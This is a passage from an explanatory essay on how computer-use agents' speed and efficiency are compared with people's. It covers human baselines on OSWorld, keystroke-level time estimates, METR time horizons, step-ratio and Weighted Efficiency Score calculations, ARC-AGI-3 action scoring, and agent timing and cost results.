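For OSWorld this gives 72.4% plus or minus 4.6 points, or about 68% to 77%. But the attempts aren't fully independent, because one careful student will do well on many tasks. If each person does $m$ tasks and the results of the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the interval becomes wider by a factor of

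$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ten students did about 37 tasks each and $\rho$ was 0.05, a small correlation, the interval would run from about 65% to 80%. For WebArena, with five students doing 34 tasks each and the same $\rho$, it would run from about 68% to 88%. The result of the second human test of WebArena falls just inside that range.

An agent that scores 74% or 76% on OSWorld is therefore level with the students, as far as anyone can tell. An agent that scores 86% is above even the wider range, but it has beaten a group of newcomers. That doesn't show it would beat an accountant at spreadsheets or a designer at GIMP, which researchers could test only by recruiting people from those professions.

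### Predicting a skilled user's time

If no skilled users are available, researchers can estimate their time from a list of actions. *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) proposes a way to predict how long an expert takes to do a task on a particular system. The researcher lists every small operation, including pauses for thought, and adds up their standard times. The standard times below come from *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993), a guide to applying the model.

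| Operator | Meaning | Standard time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key | 0.28 s |
| P | Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| B | Press or release the mouse button | 0.1 s |
| H | Move the hand between mouse and keyboard | 0.4 s |
| M | Pause for a routine mental step | 1.2 s |
| W | Wait for the system | depends on the system |

The time for a keystroke suits an average typist who is not a professional. Kieras gives 0.12 seconds for an expert and 1.2 seconds for someone unfamiliar with the keyboard. Pointing usually takes between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the distance and the size of the target. The estimated time for the whole task is

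$$T = 0.28\,n_K + 1.1\,n_P + 0.1\,n_B + 0.4\,n_H + 1.2\,n_M + W$$

where each $n$ is the number of times that the operator occurs.

One example is the task of double-spacing two paragraphs, which took an agent 12 minutes. Suppose the document is open, the paragraphs are next to each other on the screen, and the user's hand is already on the mouse. The user selects the text and picks double spacing from a submenu of the Format menu. The program responds at once, so $W$ is zero.

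| What the user does | Operators | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to start | M | 1.2 s |
| Finds the two paragraphs | M | 1.2 s |
| Points to the start of the first and presses the button | P, B | 1.2 s |
| Drags to the end of the second and releases the button | P, B | 1.2 s |
| Remembers where the command is | M | 1.2 s |
| Opens the Format menu | P, B, B | 1.3 s |
| Points to the spacing submenu | P | 1.1 s |
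| Clicks on double spacing | P, B, B | 1.3 s |
| **Total** | 3M, 5P, 6B | **9.7 s** |

A user who knows the keyboard shortcut can replace the last three rows with a hand movement and two keystrokes. That takes 0.96 seconds instead of 3.7 and brings the total to about 7 seconds. A less experienced user needs more pauses. Allowing one pause to check the selection, two to find the right menu entries, and one to check the result adds 4.8 seconds, for a total of 14.5.

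All three estimates are within the 30 seconds that Abhyankar and colleagues allowed, but they give very different ratios for the same agent. Its 12 minutes are about 50 times as long as the inexperienced user's 14.5 seconds, 74 times as long as the practised user's 9.7 seconds, and more than 100 times as long as the 7 seconds with the shortcut.

Kieras makes a similar comparison for dragging a file to the trash on a Macintosh. New and experienced users both point three times, press the mouse button once and release it once. The experienced user pauses twice and takes 5.9 seconds, while the new user pauses seven times. Kieras gives the new user's total as 12.6 seconds, but the standard values add up to 11.9. Either way, the new user takes about twice as long, although a count of mouse actions would be the same for both.

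Choosing the pauses is the weakest part of the method, and Kieras calls it the hardest. He advises that applying the same rules to every design matters more than getting each pause exactly right. Two researchers could agree on every click and still produce quite different times, because pauses make up much of the total. In the line-spacing example, they account for 3.6 of the 9.7 seconds for the practised user and 8.4 of the 14.5 seconds for the less experienced one.

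The model also assumes that the user already knows a method and makes no mistakes. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues pointed out in 1982 that models of this kind focus on idealized performance. Card and colleagues had ignored errors, given their participants practice problems, and told them how to carry out particular activities. If the user selects the wrong text, notices, and selects it again, the extra mental step and drag add 3.6 seconds, which increases the 9.7-second estimate by more than a third.

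The model suits short, familiar operations much better than whole workflows. Its standard 1.2-second pause represents the time needed to remember a file name or find an icon, and Kieras explicitly excludes long problem-solving. The model couldn't predict how long someone needs to compare receipts with bank charges in an OSWorld 2.0 task, but it could give a reasonable time for entering the amounts once the person has worked them out.

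### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The comparisons so far divide the agent's time by the person's. Human time can also measure how difficult a task is. Xie and colleagues sorted OSWorld's tasks into three groups by how long people took, then looked at how often the agent succeeded in each group, without considering the agent's speed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has developed this idea into a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning research, with some smaller computer tasks, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists their sources. METR runs each model several times on each task and relates its success to how long the task takes a person.

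The time horizon therefore measures capability rather than efficiency. A model with a one-hour horizon might take five minutes or five hours to finish a task that takes humans an hour. If the horizon doubles, the model can do longer tasks, but it may not have become any faster or cheaper.

The choice of people still affects the result. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of a group of tasks that take a specialist 20 minutes and a new employee an hour. Its horizon is 20 minutes if the researchers timed specialists and an hour if they timed new employees. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its figures are closer to how long the work takes someone with little context, such as a new hire or an outside contractor. A professional who knows the project could do more in the same time.

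METR had found that the horizon on software and research tasks doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. The results suggested a similar trend across fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. In preliminary results, the horizon for computer use on OSWorld was about a hundred times shorter than in the other fields. The horizon on software tasks was then about an hour and a half, so one a hundred times shorter would be just under a minute.

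METR warned that the data for many of these benchmarks were less robust than in its original study, and that the result for any one benchmark was fairly noisy. OSWorld's human times, for example, come from students who got many of the longer tasks wrong. Such flaws probably can't explain a hundredfold gap, but they make its exact size unreliable.

The 2025 figure is also out of date. The best agents now complete well over 80% of OSWorld tasks, so they succeed at least half the time at most task lengths in the benchmark, and it can no longer show where their success rate falls to 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 completes most OSWorld tasks but only about a fifth of those in OSWorld 2.0, so its horizon for computer use presumably lies between about two minutes and 1.6 hours, the median human times for the two benchmarks.

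That range is very wide, and its two ends aren't directly comparable, because the OSWorld times come from newcomers while the OSWorld 2.0 times are estimates for a skilled person. A skilled person would presumably need less than two minutes for the median OSWorld task, so the real difference in task length is probably greater than the difference between these times. OSWorld 2.0 also has stricter scoring. Estimating the horizon more precisely would require timing the same kind of people on both sets of tasks.

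METR still reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though with different absolute time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore no reason to expect that an agent can do eight hours of office work through a graphical interface.

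## Counting actions against a reference path

Counting actions avoids some of the problems with human times. A click counts once whether the person hesitated for one second or ten, and researchers can count the actions in a path without timing anyone. The usual measure is the step ratio, which is the agent's steps divided by the steps in a reference path for the same task. A reference path is a recorded or hand-written sequence of actions that completes the task. If the agent takes $a_i$ steps on task $i$ and the reference path has $h_i$, the step ratio is

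$$r_i = \frac{a_i}{h_i}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the agent took twice as many steps as the reference path.

There are several ways to average step ratios across a benchmark. Suppose an agent solves a short task in 5 steps against a reference of 5, and a long task in 150 steps against a reference of 50. The step ratios are 1 and 3, so their mean is 2. Dividing the agent's total steps by the total reference steps gives 155/55, or about 2.8, because the long task accounts for most of the steps. Some scores average the inverse ratio, $h_i/a_i$, which gives 0.67 here and corresponds to a step ratio of 1.5. A paper could therefore correctly report that this agent takes 1.5, 2 or 2.8 times as many steps as the reference.

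### The reference paths in OSWorld-Human

Abhyankar and colleagues wrote reference paths for all 369 tasks in OSWorld and called the collection OSWorld-Human. Most OSWorld tasks cite a source, such as a forum thread with instructions for changing a browser setting. The team translated these instructions into actions from OSWorld's list, leaving out exact coordinates, which can differ between set-ups. If a task had no source, or an ambiguous one, they worked out the steps themselves and compared them with the benchmark's own solution, such as the finished file that OSWorld stores for each LibreOffice task.

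Two computer science graduate students built the paths in two passes, then checked each other's work and agreed on a final version. The team also performed the actions in OSWorld's virtual machine and got a passing score on every task. This shows that the paths work, but not that they are the shortest possible.

Except in the operating system tasks, the reference paths contain no scripts unless the source recommends one, because Abhyankar and colleagues considered scripting beyond a typical user's ability. The paths do include keyboard shortcuts, which they expected a typical user to know. Agents are allowed to write code in any task, and one that does can finish in fewer steps than the reference path.

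The paths also show what someone would do if they knew the route before starting, not how people actually behave. A newcomer to GIMP would open some wrong menus and undo some mistakes, so their step ratio would also be above 1. An agent with a ratio of 1.5 on OSWorld-Human might well use fewer actions than the students whose attempts set the benchmark's human success rate.

Each task has two versions of its path. The single-action path counts every action as one step. The grouped path combines consecutive actions into one step if a user can carry them out correctly from the same screenshot. For example, clicking on a text field, typing a word and pressing Enter is three steps in the single-action path but one in the grouped path. The averages below are from the June 2025 version of the paper.

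| Application | Single-action steps | Grouped steps | Single divided by grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| GIMP | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Chrome | 6.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Operating system | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Thunderbird | 9.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Grouping saves the most steps in programs like Calc, where the user stays on the same sheet and the next target is already visible. It saves few steps where actions keep opening new windows. Suppose an agent follows the single-action path for a typical Calc task exactly, taking one action per step. Its step ratio is 1 against the single-action path but 2.3 against the grouped path. A high ratio against the grouped paths can therefore mean that the agent wastes actions or only that it takes them one at a time.

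### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Because a step count on its own favours agents that give up early, Abhyankar and colleagues combined steps with success in a Weighted Efficiency Score, or WES. The calculation starts with a score for the solved tasks:

$$\text{WES}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $s_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it failed. An agent that solves every task in exactly the reference number of steps scores 1. The current version of the paper then multiplies this by a penalty for the steps the agent spent on failed tasks:

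$$\text{WES} = \text{WES}^+\left(1-\frac{F}{L}\right)$$

$F$ is the mean number of steps on failed tasks and $L$ is the step limit.

Take an agent with a limit of 50 steps and four tasks:

| Task | Result | Reference steps | Agent's steps | Contribution to WES⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Solved | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Failed | not used | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | Failed | not used | 30 | 0 |

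WES⁺ is (0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.25. The failed tasks took 40 steps on average, which is 80% of the limit, so WES is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05.

The main result of the current paper is that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Abhyankar and colleagues calculated this range by dividing an agent's success rate of 41.4% by its two WES scores, 15.6% with single-action paths and 9.6% with grouped paths. These scores include the penalty for failed tasks, so the ratio can overstate the number of extra steps. In the four-task example, the same division gives 0.5/0.05, or 10, although the agent took exactly twice the reference number of steps on each of the two tasks it solved.

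Dividing by WES⁺ instead gives the right answer in the example, 0.5/0.25 = 2. This works in general. If $p$ is the success rate and $n_s$ the number of solved tasks, then

$$\frac{p}{\text{WES}^+} = \frac{n_s}{\sum_{\text{solved}} h_i/a_i}$$

which is the harmonic mean of the step ratios on the solved tasks. Dividing by WES makes this larger by a factor of $1/(1-F/L)$. In the example that factor is 5, and it comes entirely from the tasks the agent failed.

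The June 2025 version of the paper has the figures needed to correct the headline. It gave a lower range, 1.4 to 2.7 times, and reported the penalty for failures as a separate score. Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5, the agent with the 41.4% success rate, had a WES⁺ of 28.2% with single-action paths and 17.4% with grouped paths, so on solved tasks it took about 1.5 times as many steps as the single-action paths, or 2.4 times as many as the grouped paths.

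Abhyankar and colleagues later shortened the reference paths and redefined the score, and their headline figures rose from 1.5 to 2.7 and from 2.4 to 4.3. Shorter paths raise every step ratio, but the new formula is enough to explain the increase. In June, the separate penalty for failures was 0.26 for Agent S2, averaged over all tasks. The agent failed 58.6% of them, so it used about 44% of the step limit on the average failed task. Multiplying the old WES⁺ scores by the remaining 56% gives 15.7% and 9.7%, almost exactly matching the new scores. The rise therefore seems to come from counting failures, not from new evidence about wasted steps.

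The agents differed in how directly they worked. With the single-action paths from June, the ratio on solved tasks was about 1.8 for UI-TARS-1.5 and about 2.7 for InfantAgent. UI-TARS-1.5 also had the highest success rate of the 16 agents compared, at 42.5%. All 16 are now old, and the best current agents solve about twice as many OSWorld tasks as UI-TARS-1.5 did.

The penalty also makes WES a poor score for strong agents. Suppose an agent solves 368 of the 369 tasks along the reference paths and runs out of steps on the last one. Its average number of steps on failed tasks equals the limit, so its WES is zero. If it had given up on the last task after one step, its WES would be close to 1. The easiest way to raise the score is therefore to stop as soon as a task looks difficult, even if the agent would have solved it with more effort.

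An agent's WES also depends on its step limit. If the agent in the four-task example had behaved identically under a limit of 100, its WES would have been 0.15 instead of 0.05. The 16 agents had limits of 15, 50 or 100 steps. In the June version, Abhyankar and colleagues argued that using each agent's own limit is the fairest choice, because an agent with a higher limit may take more steps. But a higher limit can also raise the score of an agent that would have stopped early anyway.

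### Counting the steps people take

A reference path can also come from people doing the tasks. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people who had never used the test applications. The team works at UiPath, which sells automation software, and three of the five agents tested were versions of UiPath's own. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date from a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as copying data between documents or working in imitations of business programs like Salesforce and SAP.

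People averaged 5.6 steps on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones. They completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones. The agents' results at a screen resolution of 1080p were as follows:

| Agent | Success, simple | Steps relative to people, simple | Success, complex | Steps relative to people, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 91.2% | 1.6 | 28.4% | 1.7 |
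| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 89.0% | 1.8 | 26.9% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 84.6% | 1.9 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 1.5 | 13.4% | 1.2 |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 73.5% | 3.3 | 11.9% | 2.1 |

The ratios range from 1.5 to 3.3 on simple tasks and from 1.2 to 2.1 on complex tasks. Agents seem to come closer to human efficiency on complex tasks, but the paper does not say whether the step averages exclude failed attempts. Excluding them may make little difference on simple tasks, where most attempts succeeded, but it could change what the result means on complex tasks.

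The agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash has a ratio of 1.2 on complex tasks. If its average includes failures, the ratio mostly describes attempts that didn't work, and the agent could have lowered it by giving up sooner. If the average excludes failures, the ratio covers only the nine tasks the agent apparently solved. All the complex success rates in the table are multiples of 1/67, which suggests that the agents attempted 67 tasks instead of 90. The nine solved tasks were probably among the shorter ones, so the human average should cover the same nine. It is also unclear whether the human average includes failures, and people failed almost two in five of the complex tasks.

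The human average of 41.4 steps also depends on how tasks are weighted. It is the plain average of seven group means, which range from 3.8 steps for tasks on a project board to 75.4 for business processes, even though the groups differ greatly in size. If each of the 90 tasks had equal weight, the human average would be about 53 steps. If the agents' averages do weight tasks equally, an agent-to-human ratio of 1.2 could drop to slightly below 1.

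Cristescu and colleagues note that their ratios are close to the 1.4 to 2.7 in the June version of OSWorld-Human, and take this as confirmation that agents are generally inefficient. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two studies use different references. Cristescu and colleagues count what newcomers did, including their detours, while the OSWorld-Human paths describe a nearly ideal route. The same agent on the same tasks should therefore have a lower ratio against the newcomers than against the OSWorld-Human paths.

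Step counts also depend on what is treated as an action. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), people needed an average of 7.9 steps on a set of web tasks, while two agents needed 15.0 and 20.2. One agent's log included reading information from the screen as an action, but the human paths never do. Removing these entries would lower that agent's count without changing anything it did on the website.

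### Lostness

Researchers were comparing people's routes with ideal ones long before computer-use agents existed. Smith (1996), in *Towards a practical measure of hypertext usability*, used measures of a user's path through linked pages to rate how lost, efficient and confident the user was. The usual formula for lostness is

$$\text{Lostness} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{N}{S}-1\right)^2+\left(\frac{R}{N}-1\right)^2}$$

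$R$ is the smallest number of pages the task requires, $N$ is the number of different pages the user visited, and $S$ is the total number of page visits, including repeat visits. A user who goes straight to the goal scores 0.

Unlike a step ratio, lostness depends on the kind of detour. Suppose a task requires five pages and two users each make ten visits, so both have a step ratio of 2. If one user sees eight different pages and the other keeps returning to the same five, their lostness scores are about 0.43 and 0.5, respectively. A similar distinction would be useful for agents, since some explore an unfamiliar program while others repeat an action that has already failed.

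Some evidence suggests that such measures reflect how well people are doing. In two studies reported in *Implicit Measures of Lostness and Success in Web Navigation* (Gwizdka and Spence, 2007), people looked for information on websites. How closely a person's path matched the optimal one was the best overall predictor of success on a task, although other measures did better on some tasks. Path similarity and time were the best predictors of how lost people felt.

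However, lostness has no term for success. A user who visits five different but irrelevant pages scores a perfect 0, because the formula counts pages without checking which ones. It also leaves out everything that happens within a page, so an agent's fifty clicks on one form don't affect the score. Desktop programs don't divide neatly into pages, so researchers would first have to decide which windows, menus or states to count.

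### Ratios and step budgets

Online-Mind2Web is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) used the number of steps a human annotator needed for each task as the reference length. They divided the agent's steps by this number and averaged the ratios over the tasks the agent solved, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's Operator scored 2.6, while other agents scored about 1.0.

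Operator was nevertheless the most successful of the six agents, solving 61.3% of tasks. Four of the others solved only about 30%. Some of Operator's extra steps helped it succeed, because it routinely rechecked the task's requirements and corrected filters it had missed or set wrongly. An agent could lower its ratio by skipping those checks. It could also lower the ratio by failing tasks that need a lot of exploration, since the average covers only solved tasks.

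The ratio is also more sensitive to extra steps on short tasks. Closing one unexpected pop-up adds 0.33 to the ratio if the reference length is three steps, but only 0.05 if it is twenty. Xue and colleagues classify 83 of their tasks as easy, meaning the annotator needed at most five steps. A few extra clicks on these tasks can noticeably change an agent's average.

*MMBench-GUI* (2025), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, measures efficiency against a step budget rather than a human reference. The tasks form an ordered list, and the total budget is the number of tasks multiplied by the step limit for each. The Efficiency–Quality Area (EQA) is the area under the curve of the share of tasks solved so far against the share of the budget used. An agent scores well if it solves many tasks early.

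The order of the tasks affects the result, even when the attempts are identical. In the four-task example, the total budget is 200 steps. If the two solved tasks come first, the agent has solved half the list after spending 11% of the budget, and its EQA is 0.46. If the two failed tasks come first, it has solved half the list only after spending 51%, and its EQA is 0.26.

*From Interaction to Capability* (2026) uses a simpler version that doesn't depend on order:

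$$\text{EQA@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{a_i}{B}\right)$$

A solved task earns more credit the less of the budget $B$ it uses, and a failed task earns none. With a budget of 50, the agent in the example earns 0.8 and 0.76 for its two solved tasks, and its overall score is 0.39.

Without a reference path, neither version distinguishes a wasteful attempt from a long task. An agent that completes a 40-step task with no unnecessary actions scores 0.2, while one that takes 30 steps on a 5-step task scores 0.4. A benchmark designer could therefore raise every agent's score by choosing shorter tasks.

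A larger step budget also raises the score, so two EQA scores are comparable only if their budgets are the same. Solving a task in 10 steps earns 0.33 with a budget of 15 and 0.8 with a budget of 50. The results in *MMBench-GUI* show a similar effect in the original version. When the budget for tasks in a single application rose from 15 to 50 steps, the success rate of UI-TARS-72B-DPO rose from 23.3% to 25.3%, but its EQA rose more, from 14.3% to 19.6%.

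### The rule in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games don't involve office software, but their scoring rule is one of the most careful comparisons of agents' and people's actions. Players get no instructions and have to discover each game's rules by trial and error. On each turn, a player can either press a key or select a cell on a 64-by-64 grid, which counts as one action for both people and agents.

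According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, each completed level earns

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline. An uncompleted level earns nothing. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. Researchers rank everyone who completed the level by number of actions and take the median player, or the less efficient of the two middle players if the number is even.

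Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that an unsquared ratio would give 50% for twice the human number of actions, which wouldn't distinguish near-human play clearly enough from much weaker play. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the result. In one game, for example, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five.

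Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. Suppose an agent earns the maximum of 1.15 on the first four levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on the last. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1.15\times(1+2+3+4)+0.25\times5}{15} = 0.85$$

With a maximum of 1 per level, the score would have been 0.75. Good play on some levels can therefore make up for poor play on others but, as *Witness* (2026) points out, not for an unsolved level. If the agent fails level 5, its score for the game can't exceed 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it did on the first four levels.

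The maximum of 1.15 is recent. The rule originally used the second-best human player as the baseline and allowed at most 1 per level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why ARC Prize changed both. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions unreachable, so the second-best player's result depended partly on luck. Some players had also beaten the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one and still scored below 100%.

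The sources differ on how to apply the maximum. The technical report limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The documentation limits the squared value to 1.15, and *VISTA* (2026) gives the same formula for the official scoring program. Under that formula, an agent reaches the maximum when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score. *VISTA* therefore also reports total actions, to distinguish runs with the same score.

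This limit already matters for current models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, and scored 98.6%. It ran at its highest reasoning setting, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between turns. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, it scored 62.7% at the same setting. The action score therefore depends heavily on what the model retains from earlier turns, even with identical games and controls.

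The rule counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool calls, so an agent can replace actions with computation. In a separate test where it could run code in a sandbox, GPT-6 Astra built models of the games and wrote programs to search for solutions, including one that solved mazes. ARC Prize notes that its human participants had no such tools. Counting only actions suits a benchmark that measures how much experience an agent needs to learn a new game. In office work, where someone has to pay for the computation and wait for it, an action count would leave out much of the effort.

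### One set of attempts under several rules

The rules can give conflicting results even on a handful of attempts. The table below compares the agent from the WES example, here called A, with two others. Agent B solves the same tasks in the same way but gives up on the other two after 2 steps each. Agent C also solves task 3, in 45 steps against a reference of 9, and runs out of steps on task 4. The step limit is 50 for all three agents. The last row uses the ARC-AGI-3 formula with equal weights.

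| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Mean steps, all tasks | 25.5 | 6.5 | 29.3 |
| Mean step ratio, solved tasks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| WES⁺ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| WES | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0 |
| EQA@50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Squared ratio | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

C does everything that A does on tasks 1 and 2 and also solves another task, but it has the worst mean step ratio of the three and a WES of zero. B has the highest WES because it gives up quickly. That can be an advantage, since a user would rather hear after 2 steps than after 50 that an agent can't do something. But WES combines how quickly an agent gives up with its success and directness in one number, so a reader can't tell which of them caused a difference between two agents' scores.

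Reporting the parts separately is clearer. A, B and C all solved tasks 1 and 2, and took twice the reference number of steps on them. They differ in how many other tasks they solved and how many steps they spent on failures. Comparing agents only on the tasks they all solved means comparing them on the same work, though it favours easier tasks.

None of these measures helps if steps are counted differently for different agents. Suppose A packs three actions into each model turn and the benchmark counts turns. A still makes the same 12 clicks and keystrokes on task 2, but they now count as 4 steps, against a reference of 6 single actions. The step ratio falls from 2 to 0.67, and the task's contribution to WES⁺ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 because the formula doesn't cap it at 1.

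## Comparing time and cost

Measuring elapsed time avoids having to decide what counts as a step. An attempt takes the same time whether researchers count three clicks as three steps or as one, and they can time both a person who clicks and an agent that writes code. But an agent's time also depends on things outside the agent, such as the load on the provider's servers, and a fast attempt is of little use if the result is wrong.

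### Where an agent's time goes

Abhyankar and colleagues timed two 2025 agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, at each stage of their work on 39 OSWorld tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark. Agent S2 used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan each action and then to check whether it had worked. GTA1 used o3, another OpenAI model, to propose several actions in parallel and then to choose one. Both used a much smaller model for grounding.

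| Stage | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection or judging | 33.6% | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Looking up similar tasks at the start | 3.1% | none |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Carrying out the action | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Calls to the large model for planning, reflection and judging took 87% of Agent S2's time and 97% of GTA1's. Making every click and keystroke instantaneous would have saved each agent less than 2% of its time, while planning twice as fast would have saved Agent S2 27% and GTA1 37%. By contrast, in the keystroke-level estimate for double-spacing two paragraphs, the practised user spends about 6 of the 9.7 seconds pointing and clicking.

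The number of steps is a poor guide to how long an agent takes. When creating a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps but almost twice as long, mainly because it made several planning calls at each step and then judged the results.

Later steps were also slower, taking up to three times as long as the first ones. At each step, both agents sent the model the whole history of the attempt, including the earlier screenshots, and a model has to read its entire prompt before it can write anything. If the fixed instructions take up $b$ tokens and each step adds $s$ more, the prompt at step $k$ has $b + ks$ tokens. Over $n$ steps, the model reads a total of

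$$nb + s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds $s$ tokens to the prompt, an agent reads $55s$ tokens over 10 steps and $210s$ over 20, leaving out the fixed instructions. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the number of tokens read. An unnecessary step early in a task takes time itself and also makes every later prompt longer.

Abhyankar and colleagues put GTA1's average cost at $2.43 per task, of which planning accounted for 87%. That average may be too low, because the token totals and prices in the same analysis imply a total cost of about $307, or $7.87 per task if they cover the same 39 tasks. A single failure could cost more than either average. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, the planner correctly decided to click in the settings pane, but the grounding model kept choosing points near the browser tabs. One such loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes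 and cost $8.47.

### Speed and cost in late 2026

Current agents are much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0. It timed each run from when the agent received the instruction until it finished or reached a limit, excluding the time spent preparing the machine and checking the result. The scores below include partial credit, and the times and costs are means over all tasks, including failed ones.

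| Benchmark | Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| OSWorld | Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 15 min | $7.39 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5, low | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
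| OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |

The students who set OSWorld's human baseline took a median of 112 seconds per task, so Opus 5 and Astra now seem faster than the students. The comparison is loose because the students' median covers all 369 tasks, while the agents did a selection of 50 that leaves out tasks on live websites. The students were also newcomers. The ComponentBench timings suggest that a practised user would probably still be faster than the agents on short tasks.

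Agents are much faster than people on long tasks. The human median for OSWorld 2.0 is about 1.6 hours, more than six times Astra's average of 15 minutes. But Astra's 75% is a partial score, so it left some of the work undone. Giving up early doesn't fully explain its speed, because it averaged just under 14 minutes at high effort on the 13 tasks it completed in full at all four reasoning settings. Those tasks may also be quicker than average for people, so neither comparison gives a reliable ratio.

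Waiting for the computer now takes a larger share of the time than it did in 2025. Astra at low effort spent 75.7 of its 89.5 seconds on model calls and its own processing, and the other 13.8 seconds, or 15%, waiting for the computer. For Agent S2, screenshots and actions together took about 3%. Much of Astra's 15% is probably due to the test software, which pauses for two seconds after each group of actions. These pauses take up a much larger share of a task that lasts a minute and a half than they did when a task took 40 minutes.

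### Timing agents against experts

Students new to a program are an easy standard to beat. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people who had practised the exact tasks. Its benchmark has 113 tasks in six programs, including GIMP, LibreOffice, the data visualization tool Tableau, and MiniWord, a text editor the team built with an unusual layout. Thirty tasks are workflows that combine several functions, 50 test unfamiliar interfaces, and 33 need precise control, such as tracing the outline of an object.

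The experts were the people who designed the tasks. Each spent over two hours learning the software and then recorded their own attempts. They knew the steps in advance, but two hours of practice doesn't make someone a professional GIMP user. The team timed every agent attempt, successful or not, and stopped any that reached 30 steps. The table gives mean times in seconds. "Existing agents" are the five that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison, and the last column shows their own agent.

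| Tasks | Experts | Fastest existing agent | Slowest existing agent | Liu and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP, workflows | 18 | 139 | 1,260 | 32 |
| LibreOffice, workflows | 25 | 136 | 1,231 | 29 |
| Tableau | 16 | 135 | 924 | 28 |
| MiniWord | 48 | 153 | 857 | 41 |
| GIMP, precise control | 22 | 83 | 911 | 35 |
| LibreOffice, precise control | 11 | 138 | 782 | 39 |

Liu and colleagues write that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as the experts, though the ratios in the table run from about 3 to 71. The existing agents completed at most 10% of the tasks in any group, so almost all of their times come from failed attempts. These times measure how long an agent kept trying before it stopped or ran out of steps, and a limit of 60 steps would probably have made many of the ratios larger.

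Their own agent shows the opposite problem. It explores each program beforehand and records which functions it can and can't operate. During the test, a small model writes the whole plan at once, and the agent stops immediately if the task needs a function it failed to learn. In MiniWord it averaged 41 seconds against the experts' 48, but it completed only 37% of the tasks. Most of its speed came from stopping early, since its averages without that check were between 61 and 91 seconds.

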